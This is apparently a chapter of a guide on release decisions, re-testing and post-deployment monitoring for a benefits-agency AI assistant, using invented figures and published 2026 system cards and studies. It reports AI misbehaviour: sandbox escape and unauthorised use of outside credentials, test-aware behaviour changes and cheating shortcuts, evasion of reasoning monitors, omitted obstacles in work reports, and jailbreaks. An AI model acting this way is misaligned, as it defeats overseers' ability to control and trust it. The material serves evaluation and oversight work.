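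OWASP recommends restricting the agent first if most of a score comes from the agent's abilities and little from the underlying flaw. This advice is useful whatever the exact score. The agency could require a caseworker to approve every change of address, which would limit the damage from all 40 wordings and from any not yet found.

The scoring system is still a draft. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected release year for version 1.0. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and version 1.0 does not appear to have followed by early December. A contract or security report that uses an AIVSS score should name the version and include the underlying ratings, so that others can recalculate the score when the formula changes.

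## Deciding on release and re-testing after each change

Once the tests are over, the director of the benefits service has to decide whether claimants get the assistant. The evaluation plan already contains the thresholds, so much of the decision is a comparison of numbers. But some results may fall just short, and even a clear pass applies only until something changes. (All figures for the assistant are invented, as before.)

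### The release decision

Some thresholds in the plan are absolute, and the assistant has to meet all of them. They include the bans on telling a claimant to ignore a deadline and on changing an address without a valid code.

The more thresholds a system has to meet, the more likely a good system is to fail by chance. Suppose the assistant is good enough to pass six tests and has a 95% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, it will pass all six only about 74% of the time (0.95<sup>6</sup>). Using more questions in each test reduces these false failures.

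Repeating a failed test until the assistant passes is a poor solution because an inadequate version can pass by chance. The plan requires the assistant to ask for missing facts in at least 90 of 100 scripted conversations. A version whose true rate is 87% has about a 23% chance of passing one test and a 55% chance of passing at least one of three. After a failure, developers should fix the assistant, testers should retest it with new conversations, and the agency should keep both results.

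#### Trade-offs

The agency can trade some qualities against each other. If the assistant hands more cases to caseworkers, it will give fewer wrong answers but lengthen the telephone queue. The head of the advice team is responsible for both and could accept more handovers up to a limit set in the plan, such as 15% of conversations. A change that puts more risk on claimants should go to the director.

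AI companies face similar choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, run without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models tested, it helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic released it with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The company is still working to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block.

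Developers can sometimes improve both sides of a trade-off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Before accepting a loss on one side, the director should therefore ask whether developers have looked for a way to improve both.

#### Unclear thresholds

Outsiders can't check a release decision if they don't know what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's next threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what higher number would have reached it.

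Mowshowitz also disputes a decision about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, and potentially up to 3. If the threshold is a doubling, that estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The company would need to decide beforehand what to do when the range of estimates includes the threshold.

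#### Conditions

The director can also approve part of the system or limit its use. The agency could offer the advice to 5% of claimants, keep the address tool off, and require another decision after six weeks. Each condition needs an owner and an end date, or a temporary limit may lapse without anyone noticing.

According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers two versions of the same model under different conditions. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

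A release schedule also has to leave time for repairs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of how OpenAI's model handled attempts at biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, which earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. It released the model on 17 November, four days after SecureBio's final report. Versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

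#### Overriding a threshold

Sometimes an executive will have good reason to launch a system that has missed a threshold. Suppose the assistant asks for missing facts in 87 of the 100 conversations, but the telephone service is about to lose a third of its staff. The director could launch the advice anyway and have a caseworker check every answer that tells someone they don't qualify.

The record of an override should give the threshold and the result, the reason for the override, the measures that reduce the risk, who approved the override and when it expires. The testers should be able to add their objections. An override can't set aside a legal duty. If the agency overrides the same threshold for three releases in a row, it should either delay the next release or openly change the threshold.

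### What triggers a re-test

The plan should list the changes that require new tests, so that a developer in a hurry doesn't have to judge each one alone.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost anything, including abilities that nobody meant to change | Everything |
| Edited instructions or filters | A request for shorter answers removes the warning about deadlines | Advice questions, attacks and genuine requests that a filter might block |
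| New tool or data source | A charity's guide contains a hidden instruction | Attacks through the new route, and what happens when it fails |
| New group of users | Young people leaving care ask about rules that the questions don't cover | A trial with members of the group |
| New attack | The old security result covers only older methods | The new attack, with variations |
| New law or benefit rate | An answer that was correct is now wrong | Affected questions, once caseworkers have corrected the answer key |
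| Elapsed time | Changes too small to notice have added up | Everything |

Complaints and alarms from the running system should also prompt tests. News from elsewhere can be a reason to reassess risk even if the system hasn't changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

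#### Changes by the supplier

A vendor can change a model without changing its name. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another to Luna dated 29 October. The agency should record the exact version as well as the name, if the vendor offers fixed versions. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and enough time to test them before withdrawing the old version.

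Published evidence may also describe an earlier version than the one released. METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release. A buyer relying on such a test should ask what the developer changed afterwards.

Some changes come without notice, and the supplier may not know that they matter. The faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were in the software around the model, so staying on the same model version would not have prevented them. To catch such changes, the agency can send the assistant the same 100 questions every night and compare the share of correct answers, share of refusals, average answer length and response time with their usual ranges. Different wording alone is weak evidence that the system has changed, since the assistant rarely phrases an answer the same way twice.

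### Short tests and full tests

A full test of the assistant takes weeks of work by caseworkers, attackers and claimants, so the agency can't run one every time somebody corrects a document. It needs a short automated test for every change. This test should cover every fault that developers have fixed, attempts to change an address without a code, all 40 current rates and a random sample of other questions.

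If a fault affects 5% of questions, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected question. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 45%. Adding more questions wouldn't expose a fault like Claude Code's idle-session bug, so testers should also leave some sessions idle.

Frequent small tests can still find some faults sooner than rare large ones. Suppose a silent change makes the assistant record one wrong address in every 200. If the agency tests only once every six months, the fault will last about three months on average, and at 5,000 address changes a month, about 75 people's letters will go to the wrong address. A nightly test of 100 address changes on a copy of the database has a 39% chance of catching the fault each night, so it would find the fault in two or three days on average. This works because a single wrong address is enough to reveal the fault, whereas a two-point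 drop in the quality of advice is much harder to detect in 100 answers.

The agency could require a full test for a new model, a new tool or a new group of users, and at least once a year even if nobody reports a change. Smaller changes get the short test, plus the parts of the full test that cover what changed. The agency should also run the full test after a set number of small changes, such as 20, because edits that are harmless separately may conflict. If a short test suggests a problem, developers should hold the change until a larger test confirms the problem or rules it out.

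### Comparing two versions

A new version will almost never get exactly the same score as the old one. Suppose the true rate of correct answers has fallen from 90% to 88%, and the agency wants an 80% chance of noticing (80% power). It also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version answers a different set of questions, the number of questions per version is about:

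(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many questions, just as halving an error bar does.

#### Using the same questions

Much of the uncertainty comes from chance in which version gets the harder questions. If both answer the same ones, that source disappears. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then reveal nothing about which is better, and the comparison depends on those where the results differ. If *D* is the share of such questions and *d* is the fall in accuracy, the number needed is about:

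(1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*<sup>2</sup>))<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>

All the rows below describe a fall from 90% to 88%.

| Old version right, new one wrong | Old version wrong, new one right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 8.8% | About 3,800 |
| 6% | 4% | About 2,000 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,200 |
| 3% | 1% | About 800 |

In the first row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so using the same questions for both has no benefit. The lower rows are more typical because successive versions usually do badly on the same questions. Random variation in a version's answers also increases *D*. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this effect.

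If the agency tested both versions on the same 400 questions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about three percentage points from 96%, assuming that only the 20 inconsistent questions add noise. If it used a different 400 questions for each version, the fall would have to be about five points for the agency to have the same chance of detecting it.

#### "No significant difference"

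Suppose the new version gets 380 questions right instead of 384. It gets 12 questions wrong that the old version got right, and 8 right that the old version got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by an estimated one percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.2. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a difference.

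The agency should instead decide in advance how large a loss it can tolerate, and release the new version only if the interval rules out a larger loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the limit is two points, this version hasn't passed, and the agency needs more test questions.

Testers also need to compare each new version with a fixed earlier one. If each of eight updates in a row lowers accuracy by half a point, every comparison with the previous version may look fine while accuracy falls by four points in total.

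#### Many comparisons at once

If the agency compares the versions on 20 independent measures and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 measures, it should expect about five false results, and a team looking for improvements will usually find some among them.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 20 measures, the limit for each difference becomes 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but also makes real declines harder to detect. With 1,200 shared questions, the chance of detecting the two-point fall in the third row of the table would drop from about 80% to about 42%.

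A more practical approach is to name a few main measures in the plan and use the rest to look for possible problems. If one of those seems to have declined, testers repeat it with new questions. A false alarm has only about a one in 40 chance of recurring in the same direction. This doesn't apply to absolute rules. If the new version changes even one address without a code, the agency can act without a significance test.

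### Two comparisons from November 2026

#### GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the card's main findings, several of which compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra from September.

| What OpenAI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
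| Mentioning known obstacles when reporting on work | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted which requests the models refuse |
| Signs that the model recognises a test | More in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Evading monitors that read the model's reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra is better at it in some tests, which makes it harder to supervise |

An average of these results might show little change. But the second row would worry the benefits agency in particular, because its assistant has to tell claimants when an address change has failed. Before adopting GPT-6.2, the agency should repeat its tests with a failing database, even if the model scores better on benefit questions.

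OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding product, substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the model in other software don't automatically get those instructions.

Mowshowitz is also wary of the unchanged scores. He expects that as models improve, tests will become more misleading and the models will become harder to control, so he thinks similar results mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't show whether he is right, and a regression test can detect only the kinds of decline it measures.

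Comparisons also depend on the older model's card staying the same. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, changing the name and substance of a section on how the model reasons about grading. Anyone comparing two cards should check that a measure has the same name and definition in both.

#### Anthropic's sandbox tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. Anthropic now runs this test on new Claude models before deployment.

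*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), describes a test with more than 1,700 scenarios, built on 26 flawed sandboxes, all inside a secure outer one. The tasks may stress urgency but never authorise the model to leave the sandbox. Anthropic counts three behaviours: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation.

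*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These percentages probably correspond to Siren's count of actual use. The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is only about three scenarios in 1,700. Reliably detecting a true difference that small would take about 120,000 separate scenarios for each model. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,700, because scenarios that share a sandbox may fail for the same reason.

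How much the newer models appear to have improved also depends on the measure. Unauthorised use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, but these newer models still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. An organisation whose sandbox sits next to confidential files might care most about the second measure.

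Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models did better, though it thinks training on boundaries may have helped. Recognising that they were being tested may also have influenced the models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's separate behavioural audits found more of this awareness in Mythos 5.2 than in Opus 5.5, but did not estimate how much it changed behaviour.

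Instructions that described the sandbox and its limits, and required the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, also reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Combined with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on actions, they reduced unauthorised use to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. If a developer later deletes two sentences from the instructions to save space, much of that protection could disappear, so such an edit needs a security test even though the model is unchanged.

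### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree some future changes with it before they happen. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

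- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will introduce it and inform users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a modified version fails a test, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan.

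A hypothetical plan for the classifier that finds pneumonia in X-rays allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The new version must find at least 94% of pneumonia cases in 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and its false alarm rate must not rise by more than one percentage point. Retraining it to detect tuberculosis as well would fall outside the plan, because that gives the device a new purpose. Using it on children would also fall outside the plan if the FDA had authorised it only for adults. The manufacturer would normally have to apply again for either change.

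#### Would this work for general-purpose models?

The approach has clear advantages for models that change every few weeks. The developer must choose tests and pass marks before it sees the results, and the regulator can concentrate on unexpected changes. It also avoids a full review of every update, which could delay security fixes.

But the FDA's method depends on a defined use and changes that someone can describe in advance. General-purpose models have no defined use, and retraining can alter abilities that the developer wasn't trying to change. A plan for better coding and professional work in GPT-6.2 might not have included a test for whether the model mentions obstacles, so the model could have met every pass mark and still become worse at reporting on its own work. More tests would help only with declines that somebody had foreseen.

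The method suits the benefits assistant better than the model inside it, because the assistant has a defined purpose. The agency could pre-approve updates to benefit rates, corrections to documents and small edits to the instructions, each with its own tests. A new model, a tool that makes payments or a new group of claimants would need a fresh decision from the director. Unlike a device maker, though, the agency would be approving its own plan unless someone independent reviewed it.

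Model developers could use such plans for narrower parts of their systems, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's filters stopped about 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version's, although Anthropic considers them just as robust. The new filters could be stopping fewer harmless requests, missing more dangerous ones, or both. A change plan for the filters would set a minimum share of dangerous requests to catch and a maximum share of harmless ones to block, and would require the developer to test both before each update.

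## Monitoring a system in operation

Suppose the director approves the assistant, and claimants hold 25,000 conversations with it each month, 5,000 of which end in a change of address. (All figures for the assistant are still invented.) The tests before release covered the situations the agency thought of. They can't show how often each situation will come up, what claimants will do after reading an answer, or how their habits will change as they get used to the service.

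Even developers who test heavily miss serious problems. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning model behavior that goes against the developers' intentions. The agency therefore has to keep measuring after launch, as some government rules also require. Post-deployment monitoring includes any such measurement, from an automatic count of failed database calls to a telephone interview with a claimant.

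### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that results can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may misbehave in a simulation when it recognizes that nothing there has real consequences.

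Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one, because it can recognise a test without saying so.

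#### The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Evaluators can't easily compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion that it is being tested, because there were so few runs in which it didn't raise the possibility. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour, and it comes from one test of one early version. It also doesn't show how often the model wonders about tests while doing real work. If it does so just as often there, its test behaviour could still be typical.

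Anthropic's own audits gave a lower figure. According to cheema, they scored 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts as test-aware, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the awareness shaped a substantive choice, whereas AISI counted any run in which the model considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's and AISI's figures therefore can't confirm or contradict each other.

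#### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

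*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

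*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. But according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

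The agency can't settle this question, but it can mark a random sample of live answers with the same guide it used for the test and compare the scores. A lower live score could be due to evaluation awareness, but harder questions from real claimants are a more likely cause.

### Six things to monitor

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six categories. For each one, the table adds a signal that the agency could use and a problem that the signal would miss.

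| Category | What it asks | A signal for the assistant | What the signal would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that caseworkers mark correct | Facts that the claimant never mentioned |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of database calls that fail or take over five seconds | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
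| Human factors | Do people understand it, and is its output good? | Share of claimants who can explain their next step in a follow-up call | People who don't answer the call |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Number of claims that move to an address already used by unrelated claimants | A fraudster who uses a new address each time |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of "you don't qualify" answers that mention the right to appeal | Whether the claimant knew how to appeal |
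| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Share of people in each group who were told they don't qualify but later prove to be entitled | People who never apply again |

The categories overlap. For example, an attacker who floods the assistant with requests causes both an operational and a security problem. The categories are mainly useful for finding what a monitoring plan leaves out, since a team of engineers might fill in only the operations row.

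#### How the study was made

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. An appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

The study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject. The papers all date from June 2025 or earlier, so they predate the agent incidents of 2026.

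#### Gaps in current practice

Practitioners told NIST that they struggle to detect drift, to connect logs scattered across many systems, and to find correct answers to compare with live output. Other gaps are more organisational than technical.

Participants asked who should monitor the system and who can act on the results. The contract between the agency and its vendor should make one of them responsible for each signal and set a deadline for telling the other about a problem.

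Monitoring costs money and tends to produce bad news. Participants said that customers may not pay for it and that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. The agency could give the monitoring budget to someone other than the manager responsible for the assistant's success.

**How often to check.** The right interval between checks depends on how quickly harm builds up. A program can check every address change within minutes, while caseworkers grade a sample of advice each week and interviewers call claimants every three months. A new benefit rate should prompt an extra check the same day.

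**Privacy.** Full conversations help investigators, but they contain details of people's health and finances. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. The agency could delete most conversations after 90 days but keep answers about eligibility until the claimant's deadline to appeal has passed, since those answers may be the only evidence that the assistant misled someone.

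### From live conversations to new tests

The procedure has seven steps: log, sample, label, compare with a baseline, alert, investigate, and feed what went wrong back into the tests.

#### Log

When a letter doesn't reach its recipient, the assistant's transcript may show a correct request, while the address tool's log shows a time-out and the claims database has no entry. If each system uses its own identifiers, staff may fail to connect the three. The agency should give every conversation one identifier that all the components use. It should also store the model, instruction and filter versions, the documents the assistant retrieved, its tool calls and the resulting database record.

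#### Sample

Caseworkers can't read 25,000 conversations a month, so they need a random sample to estimate how often the assistant fails. They can also read conversations that look suspicious, such as those in which a claimant asks the same thing four times. This is a good way to find faults, but the agency must keep these cases out of the estimate, because they would make the assistant look worse than it is.

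The agency may want to check a larger share of address changes than of other conversations, because mistakes there do more harm. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of all conversations. Suppose caseworkers check 300 address changes and find 3 errors (1%), and check 300 other conversations and find 15 (5%). Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 3%. But address changes make up only a fifth of all conversations, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%, or 4.2%.

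#### Label

Questions from live use have no reference answers, so caseworkers have to supply them. Each caseworker should write down the correct answer before reading the assistant's, because a fluent wrong answer is persuasive. A second caseworker should independently grade some of the same conversations to show how often the two disagree.

Markers also need a "can't tell" option for conversations in which the claimant left out important facts. If they mark 270 of 300 answers correct, 12 wrong and 18 "can't tell", the accuracy is between 90% and 96%. Reporting only the 282 clear cases would give 95.7%, near the top of that range. The agency can return to some of the unclear cases once staff have decided the claims.

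#### What no failures can show

If caseworkers check 300 random address changes in a month and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 1% (3/300), by the 3/*n* rule used for the tests before release. At 5,000 changes a month, that rate would send 50 people's letters to the wrong place. If caseworkers notice only 80% of wrong addresses, the limit rises to about 1.2%. Ten months in a row with no errors found would lower the limit to about 0.1%, but only if neither the assistant nor its users changed in that time.

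The agency doesn't need sampling to find this fault, because a program can compare every new database record with the address the claimant typed. This comparison won't detect a claimant's typing error or a fraudster's request, so caseworkers still need to check some changes in other ways, such as by phoning claimants on a number the agency already held.

#### Compare with a baseline

Drift can begin with what people ask. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category during a baseline period, *p<sub>i</sub>*, with the share now, *q<sub>i</sub>*:

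PSI = Σ ( *q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>* ) × ln( *q<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>* )

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Topic | Baseline | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing support | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Payments | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Address changes | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Everything else | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.098** |

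By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This month's value is just under 0.1, even though the share of "everything else" has doubled. If those conversations are about tax, a topic the agency never tested, someone should review them regardless of the PSI.

Sample size also affects PSI. With four topics and a much larger baseline, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.03 in a sample of 100 conversations, but close to zero in a sample of 25,000.

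The change in topics can lower the assistant's score even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose it answers 96% of housing questions correctly, 98% of payment questions, 99% of requests about addresses and 80% of everything else. Its overall accuracy would fall from 95.6% with the old mix of topics to 94.0% with the new one, below the agency's 95% threshold. Comparing accuracy topic by topic would show developers that the assistant had not become less accurate on any of them. They should write instructions and tests for the new topics or send questions about those topics to caseworkers.

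PSI also misses some kinds of drift. If the legislature changes a benefit rate, claimants may ask the same questions as before, so the index stays at zero while the old answers become wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops also mentioned "interpretive drift", in which people change their behaviour as they use a system. Claimants might learn that short messages get quick replies and start leaving out facts that affect their entitlement. The agency could detect this by tracking message length or how often the assistant asks for missing facts.

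#### Alert

False alarms add up over repeated checks. If a daily check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. The agency should expect one or two a month from that check alone. If it runs several such checks, staff may soon start to ignore the alarms. Requiring two alarms on consecutive days reduces the monthly chance of a false alert to about 7%, but it delays the response to a real fault by at least a day. That delay may be acceptable for a small fall in accuracy, but a single address change without a valid code should be enough to trigger an alert.

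The calculation doesn't apply to a check based on a seven-day average, because each day's figure shares six days of data with the next. False alarms tend to come in runs, so two in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. The agency can set a better threshold by replaying data from several normal months and counting the alarms that would have occurred.

#### Investigate and feed back

Participants told NIST that it is often unclear what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly. Suppose accuracy on savings questions drops. An investigator should first confirm the drop with a new sample, then use the logs to see what the wrong answers have in common. If they all relied on a document that someone restored by mistake, developers can remove it and search the logs for every other conversation that used it. Staff can then contact the affected claimants, some of whom may have missed a payment.

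The last step is to add the failure to the regression tests, in several wordings, and to ask why the existing tests missed it. But the agency should keep a separate, representative set of questions for estimating accuracy. A test set gets harder as it fills with past failures, so its score no longer reflects accuracy in ordinary use and may fall even while the service improves.

### What automated reviewers miss

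Many organisations use a language model to review conversations because it can read all of them. The agency can measure what its reviewer misses by having caseworkers check a random sample of the conversations it passed.

Suppose the reviewer flags 500 of the month's 25,000 conversations, and caseworkers confirm that 200 of these contain a serious error. They then read 300 of the 24,500 that it passed and find 3 serious errors, or 1%. At that rate, the reviewer missed about 245 errors and caught fewer than half of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 3 errors, and the true share caught could be anywhere from about 22% to 71%.

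The reviewer may also share the assistant's weaknesses. If both use the same outdated rule, both will accept the old rate. A reviewer that sees only the transcript can't detect that the claimant has a disability she didn't mention, or that the database never saved her new address. Records from outside the conversation can reveal some of these errors.

Developers often use a second AI system, called a monitor, to watch an agent for harmful actions. They test the monitor on invented examples, and the results depend heavily on which examples they use. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A vendor that quotes a miss rate should therefore explain where its examples came from.

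Real examples help but have their own bias. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, it used cases staff had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. It still treats the resulting counts as lower limits. The cases people notice may be easier to detect, so the monitor could miss a larger share of the others.

Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Monitors often read the text in which an agent plans, as well as its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

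### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are a biased sample of what goes wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Others may find reporting too much trouble or not know they can do it.

The bias can reverse the agency's priorities. If the assistant gives 100 people the wrong opening hours and 20% of them complain, the agency receives 20 complaints. If it wrongly tells 400 people that they don't qualify, and only 1% realise the mistake and complain, the agency receives 4. A manager who ranks faults by the number of complaints would fix the opening hours first.

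Complaints can nevertheless reveal rare faults that random samples miss. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300. It would affect about 25 people over a month. If each has a 10% chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is about 93%. The agency should therefore use complaints to discover faults and random samples to estimate how common they are.

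Reports of incidents at other organisations can also prompt useful tests, but their number is a poor measure of risk. Workshop participants noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each incident database uses its own criteria. Small harms to thousands of people may never appear in a database, because no single case looks like an incident. The field also lacks a central body to receive reports. The agency can at least require its vendor to tell it about faults that other customers have found.

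### When to restrict or withdraw a system

The agency should decide in advance which findings will lead it to restrict the service, just as it set thresholds before the launch. It can often contain a fault without shutting down the whole service.

| Finding | Immediate action | Condition for restoring the service |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes an address without a valid code | Switch off the address tool | Developers have fixed the cause, and testers have attacked the repaired tool |
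| Wrong answers cluster around one benefit | Send questions about that benefit to caseworkers | The assistant meets the threshold on new questions |
| Accuracy falls after an update | Return to the earlier version | The update passes the re-test |
| A day's logs are missing | Switch off the address tool | Logging works, and staff have checked that day's changes |
| Serious harm continues despite narrower limits | Withdraw the assistant | The director makes a new release decision |

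Missing logs belong in the table because a day without alarms may only mean that the alarms received no data. Returning to an earlier version won't help if a new law or a new attack caused the problem, and it may not be possible because the vendor may have withdrawn the old model.

Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. Suppose the address tool gets one change in 200 wrong and telephone staff get one in 500 wrong. Moving all 5,000 monthly changes to the telephone would cut wrong addresses from 25 to 10 a month, but callers with urgent problems would wait longer. The director might instead have staff confirm only the riskiest changes, such as those on claims with a large payment due. The agency can do this only if it has kept enough trained staff.

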